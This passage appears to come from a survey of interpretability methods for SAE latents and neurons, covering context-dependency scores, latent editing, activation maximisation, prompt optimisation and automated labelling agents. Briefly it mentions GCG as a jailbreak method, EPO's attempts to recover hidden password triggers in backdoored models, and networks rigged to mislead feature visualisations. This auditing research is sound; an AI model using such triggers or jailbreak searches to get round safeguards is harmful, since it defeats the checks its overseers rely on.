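CaFE needs a forward and a backward pass for each latent on each image, and someone still has to decide which features are non-localized. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) automates a similar distinction with the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS), which is based on slightly changing a patch's surroundings while leaving its pixels alone. If the latent stays active on the same content, it probably depends on that content, but if the activation moves elsewhere, it probably depends on the wider context.

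For each latent, they take the five images that activate it most. They enlarge each image by one patch in both directions and cut out two crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. With a 14 by 14 grid, the crops share a block of 13 by 13 patches with identical pixels. The only differences are the patches' positions in the frame and a strip of content along the edges. The latent's activations on the shared block form one map per crop, and each map is rescaled to add up to 1. The score is the average distance between the two maps:

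$$\text{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\text{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big), \qquad D = 13\sqrt{2} \approx 18.4.$$

Think of each map as a heap of sand spread over the grid. The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the least work, measured as sand times distance, needed to turn one heap into the other. Dividing by the diagonal $D$ makes grids of different sizes comparable. A latent that stays on the same object scores 0. If all its activation moves three patches across and four down, the distance is 5 and the score is 0.27.

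In three versions of CLIP, most latents had low scores, with separate peaks at higher values. For each model, Ro and colleagues set a threshold to separate the low-scoring latents from the high-scoring ones. They then removed each group's contribution from the patch vectors and trained a linear model to label every pixel of a scene. The last three columns give its accuracy as mean IoU, in per cent.

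| CLIP encoder | Threshold | Latents with high CDS | Nothing removed | Low CDS removed | High CDS removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 0.14 | 7,247 of 24,576 | 25.9 | 11.7 | 26.0 |
| L/14 | 0.20 | 4,881 of 32,768 | 26.7 | 13.9 | 26.4 |
| L/14, 336 pixels | 0.13 | 10,445 of 32,768 | 24.9 | 15.5 | 24.0 |

Removing the low-scoring latents did much more damage, which fits the view that they carry local detail. But the high-scoring latents are fewer and are active mainly at outlier tokens. Outlier tokens are a few patches, often in plain background, whose vectors are unusually long and seem to store information about the whole image. In CLIP B/16, the high-scoring latents had an average activation of 83 at outlier tokens and 1.7 elsewhere. Since they hardly affect most patches, removing them should do little harm to a task that labels every pixel.

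The results for classifying whole images are less consistent. Removing the high-scoring group slightly improved accuracy in all three models. Removing the low-scoring group reduced it in two but raised it from 80.7 to 82.9 per cent in the 336-pixel model. Ro and colleagues suggest that global features become more useful for classification as models or images get larger.

CDS measures whether an activation moves, which is not quite the same as how much of the image the latent depends on. A latent that activates only on a dog's head, and only when the rest of the dog is visible, would score low. Rescaling the maps also hides changes in strength, so a latent whose activation halves everywhere between the two crops scores 0. A latent that responds to the centre of the frame, whatever is there, moves by one patch diagonally relative to the content. Its score is $\sqrt{2}/18.4 = 0.077$, below the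 threshold, so it counts as local even though it ignores the content.

Ro and colleagues report that high-scoring latents tend to have diffuse activations and top images with less in common. They judged this from the images and activation maps, but Han and colleagues found the same kind of evidence misleading for latents such as "three". Some of the high-scoring latents may therefore have a clear meaning that only an attribution map would reveal. CDS takes little enough compute to run on every latent, so it could be used to pick out the latents that most need attribution.

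### Editing a latent and looking at the result

Knowing the right region may not be enough to tell what a latent represents. A bird's feathers, for example, have a colour, a texture and a pattern, all in the same patches. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show that this is especially a problem for fine-grained categories, such as species of bird or models of car, where the images are alike and small differences matter. In one of their examples, two latents are active on nearly the same images and regions, but one represents whether a pattern is present and the other represents how dense it is. A heatmap would be correct for both latents but would not distinguish them.

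Their method, RecSAEI, changes the latent and turns the result back into a picture. Let $h_p$ be the vector at patch $p$, $z_{p,k}$ the latent's activation there and $w_k$ its decoder direction. Multiplying the activation by $\gamma$ changes the vector to

$$h_p' = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k.$$

As in the interventions of Stevens and colleagues, the SAE's reconstruction error does not affect the result. Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the latent's contribution, and setting $\gamma = 4$ quadruples it. The edit applies only to the smallest set of at least four patches that holds 80 per cent of the latent's total activation. The vectors then pass through the encoder's last layer and into a separate network trained to reconstruct images from them.

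The top images for one latent suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the tail's pose, its prominence or the bird being in flight. Raising the latent's activation turned the tail white and changed little else, which suggests that the latent responds to the tail's colour.

Gu and colleagues tested whether such pictures help predict activations on new images. For each of 1,000 latents per dataset, they chose five pairs of images that were similar overall but differed greatly in the latent's activation. The language model GPT-5.6-Terra had to pick the image with the higher activation in each pair, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The table shows its accuracy, in per cent, for latents from the image encoder DINOv3. NABirds and CUB are bird datasets.

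| Evidence given to the model | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description written from top images | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images with heatmaps | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and edited images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

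Accuracy on fine-grained categories stayed below 68 per cent in the first two rows, which supports the claim that top images and regions are insufficient for these categories. Edited images raised accuracy there by only one or two points. Ordinary images with low activation raised it by about six and are much easier to obtain. On ImageNet, the edited images made the results worse. With a second encoder, SigLIP 2, adding them to the other two kinds of image improved accuracy on all four datasets by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

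The benefit also depended on showing the images directly. In a smaller test with 200 latents from NABirds, adding edited images to the other two kinds raised accuracy from 69.4 to 72.9 per cent. When a model first summarised the evidence in one sentence, adding them changed accuracy from 67.3 to 67.1 per cent. The edited images may contain information that a short description can't convey, or they may make it easier to match pictures by appearance. This test provides no evidence that edited images improve written labels when low-activation images are already available.

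### What the decoder adds

The decoder could also introduce misleading changes. It learned to produce realistic images, so if white tails usually come with dark wings in its training data, it might darken the wings when an edit whitens the tail. Comparing the edited picture with a reconstruction from the unedited vectors removes errors common to both, but not details that the decoder adds in response to the edit.

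One can partly check for this by running the edited picture through the encoder again and measuring the latent. For latents at image patches, Gu and colleagues found that the activation moved in the intended direction, up when the edit was meant to show more of the feature and down when it was meant to show less, in only 64.4 per cent of cases. A picture that fails this check is poor evidence of what the latent responds to, even if the visible change is clear.

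The figure was 87.0 per cent for latents at the class token. The decoder can't use the class token, so to activate these latents, Gu and colleagues used gradients to find the patch latents that influence the target, then edited many of them together. They also tried changing the patch vectors directly along the gradient. At one strength, this raised the target's activation inside the network by 342.5, but after decoding and re-encoding, the activation was 18.5 lower than before the edit because the image had collapsed. An edit of the same size using 256 patch latents raised the activation by 99.8 inside the network and by 33.9 after decoding and re-encoding.

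The two measurements differ because an edit moves the vector along the latent's decoder direction, while the encoder determines whether an input activates the latent, and the two need not match. This mismatch also limits the steering method of Ferrando and colleagues. Their method avoids an image decoder by having a language model describe the altered vectors, but a language model can also add details of its own. Unlike an edited picture, a description cannot be run back through the encoder to check the activation. If an edited picture raises the activation, it is a new input that activates the latent more strongly than the original.

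## Constructing an input by optimisation

Activation maximisation builds an image from random noise, whereas an edited photograph keeps most of its original content. The method changes the pixels step by step, each time in the direction that raises the feature's activation. Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009, and people often call the resulting images feature visualisations.

The direction comes from backpropagation, which gives the gradient of the activation $f(x)$. For each pixel value, this is the rate at which the activation would change if the value rose slightly. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes one step as

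$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed. The steps lead towards a local maximum, where no small change to the image raises the activation further, although a very different image might still activate the feature more.

Without further constraints, the result usually looks like noise, largely because an image has so many pixels. Suppose that each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image runs from 0 to 1, and that the activation changes at an average rate of 0.01 per unit of each value. Moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation, which is too little for most people to notice, adds about $150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 15$ to the activation. A recognisable object requires many pixels to change together, and the gradient does not favour such changes. Szokalski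 and Modrzejewski (2026) point out in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* that convolutional layers also produce a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

### Keeping the image recognisable

The usual remedy is a regulariser, a penalty $R(x)$ on images that look unnatural. The aim is then to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(f(x) - \lambda R(x)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has only 1. If the first row gives an activation of 10 and the second 8.5, then with $\lambda = 1$ they score 7 and 7.5, and the smoother row wins. The winner is no longer the input that activates the feature most.

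*SALVE* (2025), which optimises images for SAE latents, also randomly shifts, scales, rotates and crops the image before each step. This discourages patterns that activate the latent only in one exact position. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) treats the image as a sum of waves, fixes the strength of each frequency and optimises only how the waves line up. This rules out images with far more fine detail than a photograph.

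Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimised inputs for SAE latents in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They started from a picture they had made by steering the generator with the same latent. When they started from noise instead, every feature in their tuning tests collapsed into noise. For one latent, the optimised image showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The latent's top dataset images had no common object or texture, only a diagonal composition that a viewer could easily have missed. The optimised image reached an activation of 10.6, while the highest values in normal use were between 3 and 4.

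They also optimised images to activate single channels of the same layer, without an SAE. The image for one channel was a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and fur. It raised the channel's activation to 14.3, well above the normal range of 3 to 5. The optimisation had succeeded, but the image was still hard to interpret.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose their settings by eye. This weakens the evidence, because if the settings are adjusted until the picture looks right, its resemblance to the dataset images is no longer an independent check on the label. For one latent, stronger regularisation changed the picture from a muddy texture to a clear cable, like the cables in the latent's dataset images. They suggest that the regulariser helped the search escape a poor local maximum.

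### Several triggers for one neuron

A neuron that responds to both red and green peppers may produce an image that mixes the two. Running the optimisation again from different noise often doesn't help, since Erhan and colleagues found that it usually led to the same picture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, solved this by changing the starting image. For an output neuron of an image classifier, the procedure is as follows:

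1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of the neuron's class and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each.
2. Reduce these to two coordinates, so that images the network represents similarly lie close together on a plane.
3. Divide the plane into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximisation from each of the ten averages.

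Optimising images for the "grocery store" neuron gave rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. Optimising for the "bell pepper" neuron gave separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers. Neurons in the middle of the network don't correspond to a class, so for these Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that produced the highest activation.

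Because the starting points come from a dataset, the method can miss any kind of trigger that the dataset lacks. It also returns ten pictures however many kinds of trigger the neuron has, so someone still has to judge which pictures show different kinds.

### Searching without a gradient

Neuroscientists also want to find the images that activate cells in the visual cortex, but they can't backpropagate through a brain. *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) describes XDream in detail. This method needs only the response to each image. It combines a genetic algorithm with an image generator, which turns a list of numbers (a code) into a picture. The algorithm starts with 20 codes, shows the pictures generated from them, and makes the next 20 codes by recombining and randomly altering those whose pictures got the strongest responses.

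Recording from neurons is slow, so Xiao and Kreiman tested XDream mainly on artificial networks, without using the networks' gradients. For one unit, XDream reached an activation of 72.42 after 500 generations, or 10,000 images, while the best of the 1.4 million photographs in ImageNet reached 40.55. XDream beat the best photograph for the large majority of units across seven networks. Earlier work with macaques had also found images that activated neurons more strongly than a large set of natural images did.

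The generator acts as a regulariser, because the search can only reach pictures that it can produce. When Xiao and Kreiman let the genetic algorithm change pixels directly, it did poorly except in an early layer. The pictures still need not be realistic. For a unit that detects loudspeakers, the result had parts that resembled a loudspeaker but did not show one. (A related approach, in *DEXTER* (2025), optimises the text prompt for an image generator.)

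A more recent alternative for the brain is to train a model to predict its responses, then use the model's gradient to optimise an image. This avoids the many repeated measurements that a genetic algorithm needs. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) applied this method to brain scans. When people in a scanner were shown some of the resulting images, those optimised for a brain region reliably activated it.

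### Do optimised images help people?

By 2020, feature visualisations were a standard tool, but nobody had measured how well they helped people predict the activations of units in the middle of a network. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit of the classifier Inception V1 and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The 18 reference images were optimised in one condition and were photographs from ImageNet in the other.

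| Reference images | Photographs | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine highest and nine lowest, first experiment (10 people) | 92% | 82% |
| Nine highest and nine lowest, second experiment (23 people) | 91% | 72% |
| One highest only, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the optimised images helped. (The paper's abstract gives 65 per cent for the single optimised image.) But photographs, which Borowski and colleagues included only as a simple baseline, helped more in every condition. Participants also answered 3.7 seconds faster with them. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that earlier researchers had picked for their clear visualisations gave similar results to random ones.

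One objection is that the test favours photographs because the questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. This defence is fair if the aim is to label a feature, but the test can't show whether optimised images reveal anything about unusual inputs.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 online participants. The largest network had 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. Neither more parameters nor more training images made units easier to interpret. Photographs helped participants more than optimised images did for every network, with scores of about 80 per cent. Optimised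 images worked better for a network trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to its input, but photographs still helped much more.

The test was also easy, because the two photographs in each question came from the extremes of the unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used photographs with slightly less extreme activations, around the 99th percentile. Scores then fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimised images. Seeing the images that activate a unit most strongly, whether photographs or optimised, gave people little idea of how it behaves over most of its range. Both studies concern individual units, many of which may be polysemantic, so people might do better with SAE latents.

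### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that an optimised image can be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. They connected two Inception V1 units, one for feathers and one for doughnuts, to a new unit, along with a detector that distinguishes photographs from images being optimised. The new unit copies the feather unit on photographs and the doughnut unit on everything else. Activation maximisation therefore produces an image of a doughnut, even though the unit responds to feathers in photographs. Scrambling the visualisations of the whole last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

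In a second trick, Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds any that natural images produce, a level that optimisation reaches. Optimising for each of the 512 units in a layer of another classifier, ResNet-50, then produced nearly the same picture, and the classifier's accuracy did not change.

Few networks contain such traps, so they also examined an ordinary one. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by photographs of a class with those produced by the image optimised for that class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0. Some difference is expected in early layers, which respond to texture and colour, but it persisted in layers that are supposed to represent parts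 of objects. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest activations can't guarantee a better prediction of the activation on other inputs than guessing the midpoint between those two activations. For example, $f(x) = x^{10}$ and $g(x) = x^{0.1}$ both increase steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.5$, $f$ is about 0.001 and $g$ is about 0.93.

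The same reasoning applies to the top photographs in a dataset, which also come from one end of the range. But it describes the worst case. Borowski's participants did much better than chance, so the extremes of real units carry some information. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to come up with ideas about a unit, but not to confirm them.

### From pixels to words

Gradient ascent doesn't work directly on text because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a small amount. One alternative is to optimise the vectors that represent words inside the model. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) did this for 924 neurons of BERT, an early language model from Google. Each input was a weighted sum of the vectors for all 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary, with no limit on the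 weights. The optimised inputs gave an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best single word.

This gap means that single words use only about 3 per cent of the range that arbitrary vectors can reach. It doesn't establish that individual neurons do not encode words, though Baeumel and colleagues take it as evidence for that. A neuron that did encode a word could still respond more strongly to a meaningless vector that BERT never receives in normal use. The optimised inputs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the nearest word, while even "sofa" and "unit" have a similarity of 0.15. Baeumel and colleagues used no regulariser and acknowledge that their inputs may be adversarial. The baseline also covers only single words, and a word in a sentence might activate a neuron more than the word alone.

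The method can recover a word when the input is optimised for more neurons at once. For each of 100 words, an input was optimised to activate the 250 neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum. In 67 per cent of cases, the word nearest to the resulting input was the original word.

The other approach is to search among real tokens. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, introduced Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which scores a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens by

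$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, C(t), \qquad C(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Here $f(t)$ is the feature's activation, and $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. The cross-entropy $C(t)$ is low for ordinary text and high for gibberish. Nobody knows in advance which $\lambda$ will give the most useful prompt, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10:

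1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to estimate how the score would change if any token in the vocabulary replaced the one at each position.
3. At every position, keep the 512 most promising replacements. Make 32 new prompts from each old one, each with one random replacement from these lists.
4. Run the model on all 256 new prompts, and for each value of $\lambda$ keep the one with the best score.
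5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt and continue from there.

Step 4 is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but swapping a whole token is a large one. Step 5 is an attempt to escape local maxima.

Thompson and colleagues examined one neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open language model. The neuron responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Three of the prompts they found show how $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between activation and fluency.

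| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 | 7.38 | 1.21 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 2.45 |

The third prompt is best if fluency is given little weight, and the first is best if it is given more. For comparison, 12-token passages from the Pile, a large text dataset, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 (standard deviation 1.1).

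The neuron also responds strongly to misspellings such as "exmaple" and to combinations of phrases such as "ie example, if". Thompson and colleagues infer that it detects several phrases and sums the evidence for them. However, many unrelated prompts also produce activations below about 5, so "example" describes only the neuron's strongest activations.

### Comparing methods on SAE latents

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) turned the task into a benchmark, with 205 SAE latents from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It also introduced two variants of EPO, which changes one token at a time and so gets stuck when an improvement needs several changes at once. EPO-Assist periodically has GPT-4o write new variations of the current prompts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with a random selection of others, and has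 a second language model fill in the rest.

The table shows how often each method activated the latent more strongly than the top examples from a text corpus, and how often it beat standard EPO. It counts only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), originally developed to jailbreak chatbots, is roughly EPO with one prompt and no fluency penalty. GPT-4o wrote prompts on its own, using the corpus examples and an automatically generated description of the latent.

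| Method | Beat corpus examples | Beat standard EPO |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95.1% | – |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 57.0% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 60.0% |
| GCG | 68.8% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 2.7% |

The optimised prompts sometimes showed that a latent's label was inaccurate. GPT-4o wrote prompts based on the automatic description of one latent, but they hardly activated it. Prompts optimised with EPO showed that this latent mostly responds to the digit 1. For another latent, the corpus examples pointed to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

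The limit on fluency was loose, though. A cross-entropy of 9 means the language model assigned each token a typical probability of about 1 in 8,100. Some of the advantage over corpus text may therefore come from prompts that few people would write.

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B and ranked the older methods differently, with GCG beating EPO on 63 per cent of latents. The two results are compatible because Graham and colleagues excluded most of GCG's prompts for being too garbled, while Cardoso and colleagues compared activations alone and used GCG to optimise six prompts independently. Their method, ADAPT, first builds prompts from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, then improves them by swapping tokens. It keeps several groups of prompts separate so that variations on one prompt don't replace all the others. ADAPT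 beat GCG on 70 per cent of latents and EPO on 79 per cent.

They also questioned whether fluency is worth pursuing. Three raters judged how clearly prompts for 60 latents showed the pattern that each latent responds to. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings, while ADAPT's prompts scored higher. GCG prompts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret (a correlation of 0.65), even though many were gibberish. But the raters had already seen an explanation and corpus examples for each latent, and it is easier to recognise a known pattern in a garbled prompt than to discover an unknown one.

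### Triggers that no dataset contains

Even if photographs make better references, defenders of optimisation can argue that it finds triggers that no dataset contains. Thompson and colleagues argue this about prompts that combine "example" with "i.e.". Cardoso and colleagues add that a dataset can't separate two properties that always occur together in it, such as a topic and a language.

Some of these triggers are just rare. People do type "exmaple", and a large enough corpus would include it, but optimisation finds it with less compute. With the settings above, one run of EPO processes about 77,000 prompts of 12 tokens, or 0.9 million tokens. For comparison, Thompson and colleagues searched 500 million tokens of the Pile. Ignoring the compute needed for gradients, scanning that corpus takes as much compute as optimising prompts for about 540 features, so optimisation takes less compute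 for a few features and more for thousands.

The advantage is smaller for ordinary-looking text. At a cross-entropy of 4, the optimised prompts for the "example" neuron exceeded the best corpus passages by 1 to 1.5. Thompson and colleagues also used random directions in the model's residual stream as targets. For these, when they considered only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, a scan of 100 million tokens did slightly better than EPO.

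How much a strange trigger matters depends on the purpose. An auditor should care about any prompt, however odd, that activates a dangerous feature, because an attacker could type it. The same prompt may distract someone writing a label. The traps of Geirhos and colleagues show that behaviour above the natural range can be unrelated to behaviour within it, and "ie example, if" might reflect a quirk in how the neuron adds up evidence more than its usual role.

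A failed search is weak evidence that no trigger exists. In 60 runs of EPO on the "example" neuron that differed only in their random starting prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could have missed the pattern. Graham and colleagues also ran EPO on models with hidden passwords that changed their behaviour. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5 per cent of attempts and never recovered a longer one, probably because finding one correct token doesn't improve the score until the others are in place.

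## Generating inputs to test a hypothesis

Optimising an input with gradients requires no idea of what a feature represents, but a researcher who already has a guess can test it more directly by generating inputs that fit it and checking whether they activate the feature. For example, if the top images for a latent all show a bird on a branch, a text-to-image generator can supply images of birds on a lawn and of branches without birds. If the branches activate the latent and the birds on the lawn don't, "bird" was the wrong guess. The researcher can then change the guess to "thin branching lines" and test it on images of roots, antlers and cracked glass.

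*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) automates this loop of guessing, generating, measuring and revising. Its system, MAIA, is a vision-language model that writes and runs short programs. These programs can fetch the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate a neuron most, generate new images from text, edit existing images, and measure the neuron's activation on any of them. For example, MAIA tested one neuron on an image of a pet wearing a bow tie and an image of a child wearing one.

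MAIA's labels were best when it began with the photographs that activated a neuron most and then tested its guesses on generated images, and using either kind of image alone gave worse results. For 85 artificial neurons built to respond to known concepts, human judges preferred MAIA's label in 73 per cent of comparisons with a label based only on the most activating images. But Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA is prone to confirmation bias and draws conclusions from small samples, so a person still has to check its work.

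The loop is also expensive. Labelling 100 neurons with MAIA and GPT-4o cost $65 for one network and $116 for another, according to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025). At those rates, labelling every latent in an SAE with 8,192 latents would cost about $5,000 to $10,000. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA adapted to smaller models that run locally, and prompts it to give an answer after 25 rounds of experiments.

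### The activation rate

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test each guess only once, which makes the results easier to compare across neurons. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Keep only neurons with a clear preference, meaning that the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations is at least about ten times the median.
2. Take the 20 photographs that activate the neuron most, crop them to the most active region, and group similar crops together.
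3. Use CLIP to find the two concepts from a fixed list that best match each group.
4. Generate images of each concept with Stable Diffusion.
5. Measure how many of these images strongly activate the neuron.

The result of the last step is the activation rate. For $M$ generated images $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and a neuron with activation $a(x)$, it is

$$\text{AR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[a(x_m) > T],$$

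where $T$ is the activation that only 1 per cent of the photographs in the probe dataset exceed. One neuron's top photographs suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The activation rate was 0.98 for the first and 0.26 for the second, so the beards were probably incidental.

The table shows the mean activation rate for neurons near the end of ResNet-50, an image classifier. CLIP-Dissect matches activations to words without testing the result.

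| Method | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, without verification | 72.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, full method | 86.3% |

The full method discards every guess that scores below the initial mean and then recomputes the mean from the rest. This raises the mean without improving any of the guesses. For example, if four guesses have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, discarding the last two raises the mean from 0.6 to 0.85. The fairer figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect is therefore 72.9 per cent, although it still leaves out neurons without a clear preference. Discarding bad labels helps anyone who needs a reliable subset, but the mean doesn't show how many neurons end up without a label.

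The activation rate also doesn't show when a label is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs, images of golden retrievers will activate it almost every time, so the label "golden retriever" will get a nearly perfect score. Finding this mistake requires testing images that the label excludes but that might still activate the neuron, such as poodles and wolves.

### Revising labels for text features

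Near misses are easier to produce in text, because a language model can change a single word. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 to propose four explanations for a feature from ten activating texts. GPT-5 then writes a test for each explanation and, based on the measured activation, accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another test.

The public database Neuronpedia labeled one feature in the language model Qwen3-4B "English negative contractions using 'n't'". But "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, and further tests showed that it responds to "can't". Another feature, in Gemma 2 2B, had a label about locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. Tests confirmed this label and also showed that "He turned the lock on the door" does not activate the feature.

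Han, Xu and colleagues compared their labels with Neuronpedia's on 120 features from three models. They measured generative accuracy, which is high if texts written from the label activate the feature, and predictive accuracy, which is high if the label helps to predict activations on existing text. Averaged over all models and layers, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.59 with theirs, while predictive accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The gain was larger on the measure that most resembles the loop's own tests. Like the activation rate, generative accuracy also favours narrow labels, because it is easier to write a text that activates a feature if the label gives the exact word.

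In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) guard against narrow labels by testing each one on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not. Revision changed one label from technology and troubleshooting to informal French, which mainly activated the feature.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the labels, a revised label ranked first for 79 per cent of 300 features. But up to four revised labels competed with one original, and if all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80 per cent of the time. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, the figure was 64 per cent, so the original label ranked first more often than chance would predict. Revision clearly helped in some cases, but these results don't show that a typical revision is better than the first guess.

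Generated texts can also be used to search for a feature. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), an AI agent receives a concept and must find the SAE latent that represents it. The agent can submit up to 64 of its own texts per request.

### Features that look clean but miss inputs

If a text fits a feature's label but doesn't activate the feature, either the label is wrong or the feature is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid this ambiguity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by testing features without labels. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activate a feature and have it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it.

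They sampled 10,000 of the about one million latents in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 of the sampled latents were suitable for the test. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test of interpretability, 82 (6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

With only ten texts per latent, some low scores will be due to chance. A latent that is active on 80 per cent of suitable texts would score 0.5 or less about 3 per cent of the time. Its probability of scoring 0.2 or less is under 1 in 10,000, so chance can't explain the 23 worst cases.

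Poor generated texts are also unlikely to explain the failures. Human annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with texts that did activate it, without knowing which kind they were judging. They rated 79 per cent of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83 per cent of real activating texts.

A latent whose top examples are all harmful requests may therefore miss many other harmful requests. The examples support the claim that a text is probably a harmful request if the latent is active, but someone using the latent as a detector also needs to know how often it is active on harmful requests. A latent with low sensitivity could be following a narrower rule that neither the language model nor the annotators noticed, rather than behaving erratically, but the obvious label would still be too broad.

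Average sensitivity falls as SAEs get larger, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of SAE. One likely reason is that a larger dictionary has more specific latents, like the one for "short", which leave gaps in the range of inputs that general latents respond to.

These figures apply only to common latents that respond to short passages. To qualify, a latent had to be active in at least 15 passages from a sample of two million tokens and stay active on at least 90 per cent of its examples after they were cut to about 20 tokens. These criteria excluded 79 per cent of latents in the largest SAEs, so the sensitivity of those latents remains unknown.

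### Getting a label from a blank image

Ferrando and colleagues get a first guess without a probe dataset by steering a blank image and using the language model's description of it as the label. This takes about a fifth of the compute needed to describe five top images. (The SAE itself still had to be trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs.)

They also tried a hybrid, which shows the model the latent's top five images and adds the latent's direction to the encoder's vectors for those images. To compare the labels, they generated images from each label with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and measured the AUROC, the probability that a generated image activates the latent more strongly than a random ImageNet photograph. An uninformative label should score about 0.5.

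| Source of the label | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Top images, inactive patches hidden | 0.723 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Top images with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
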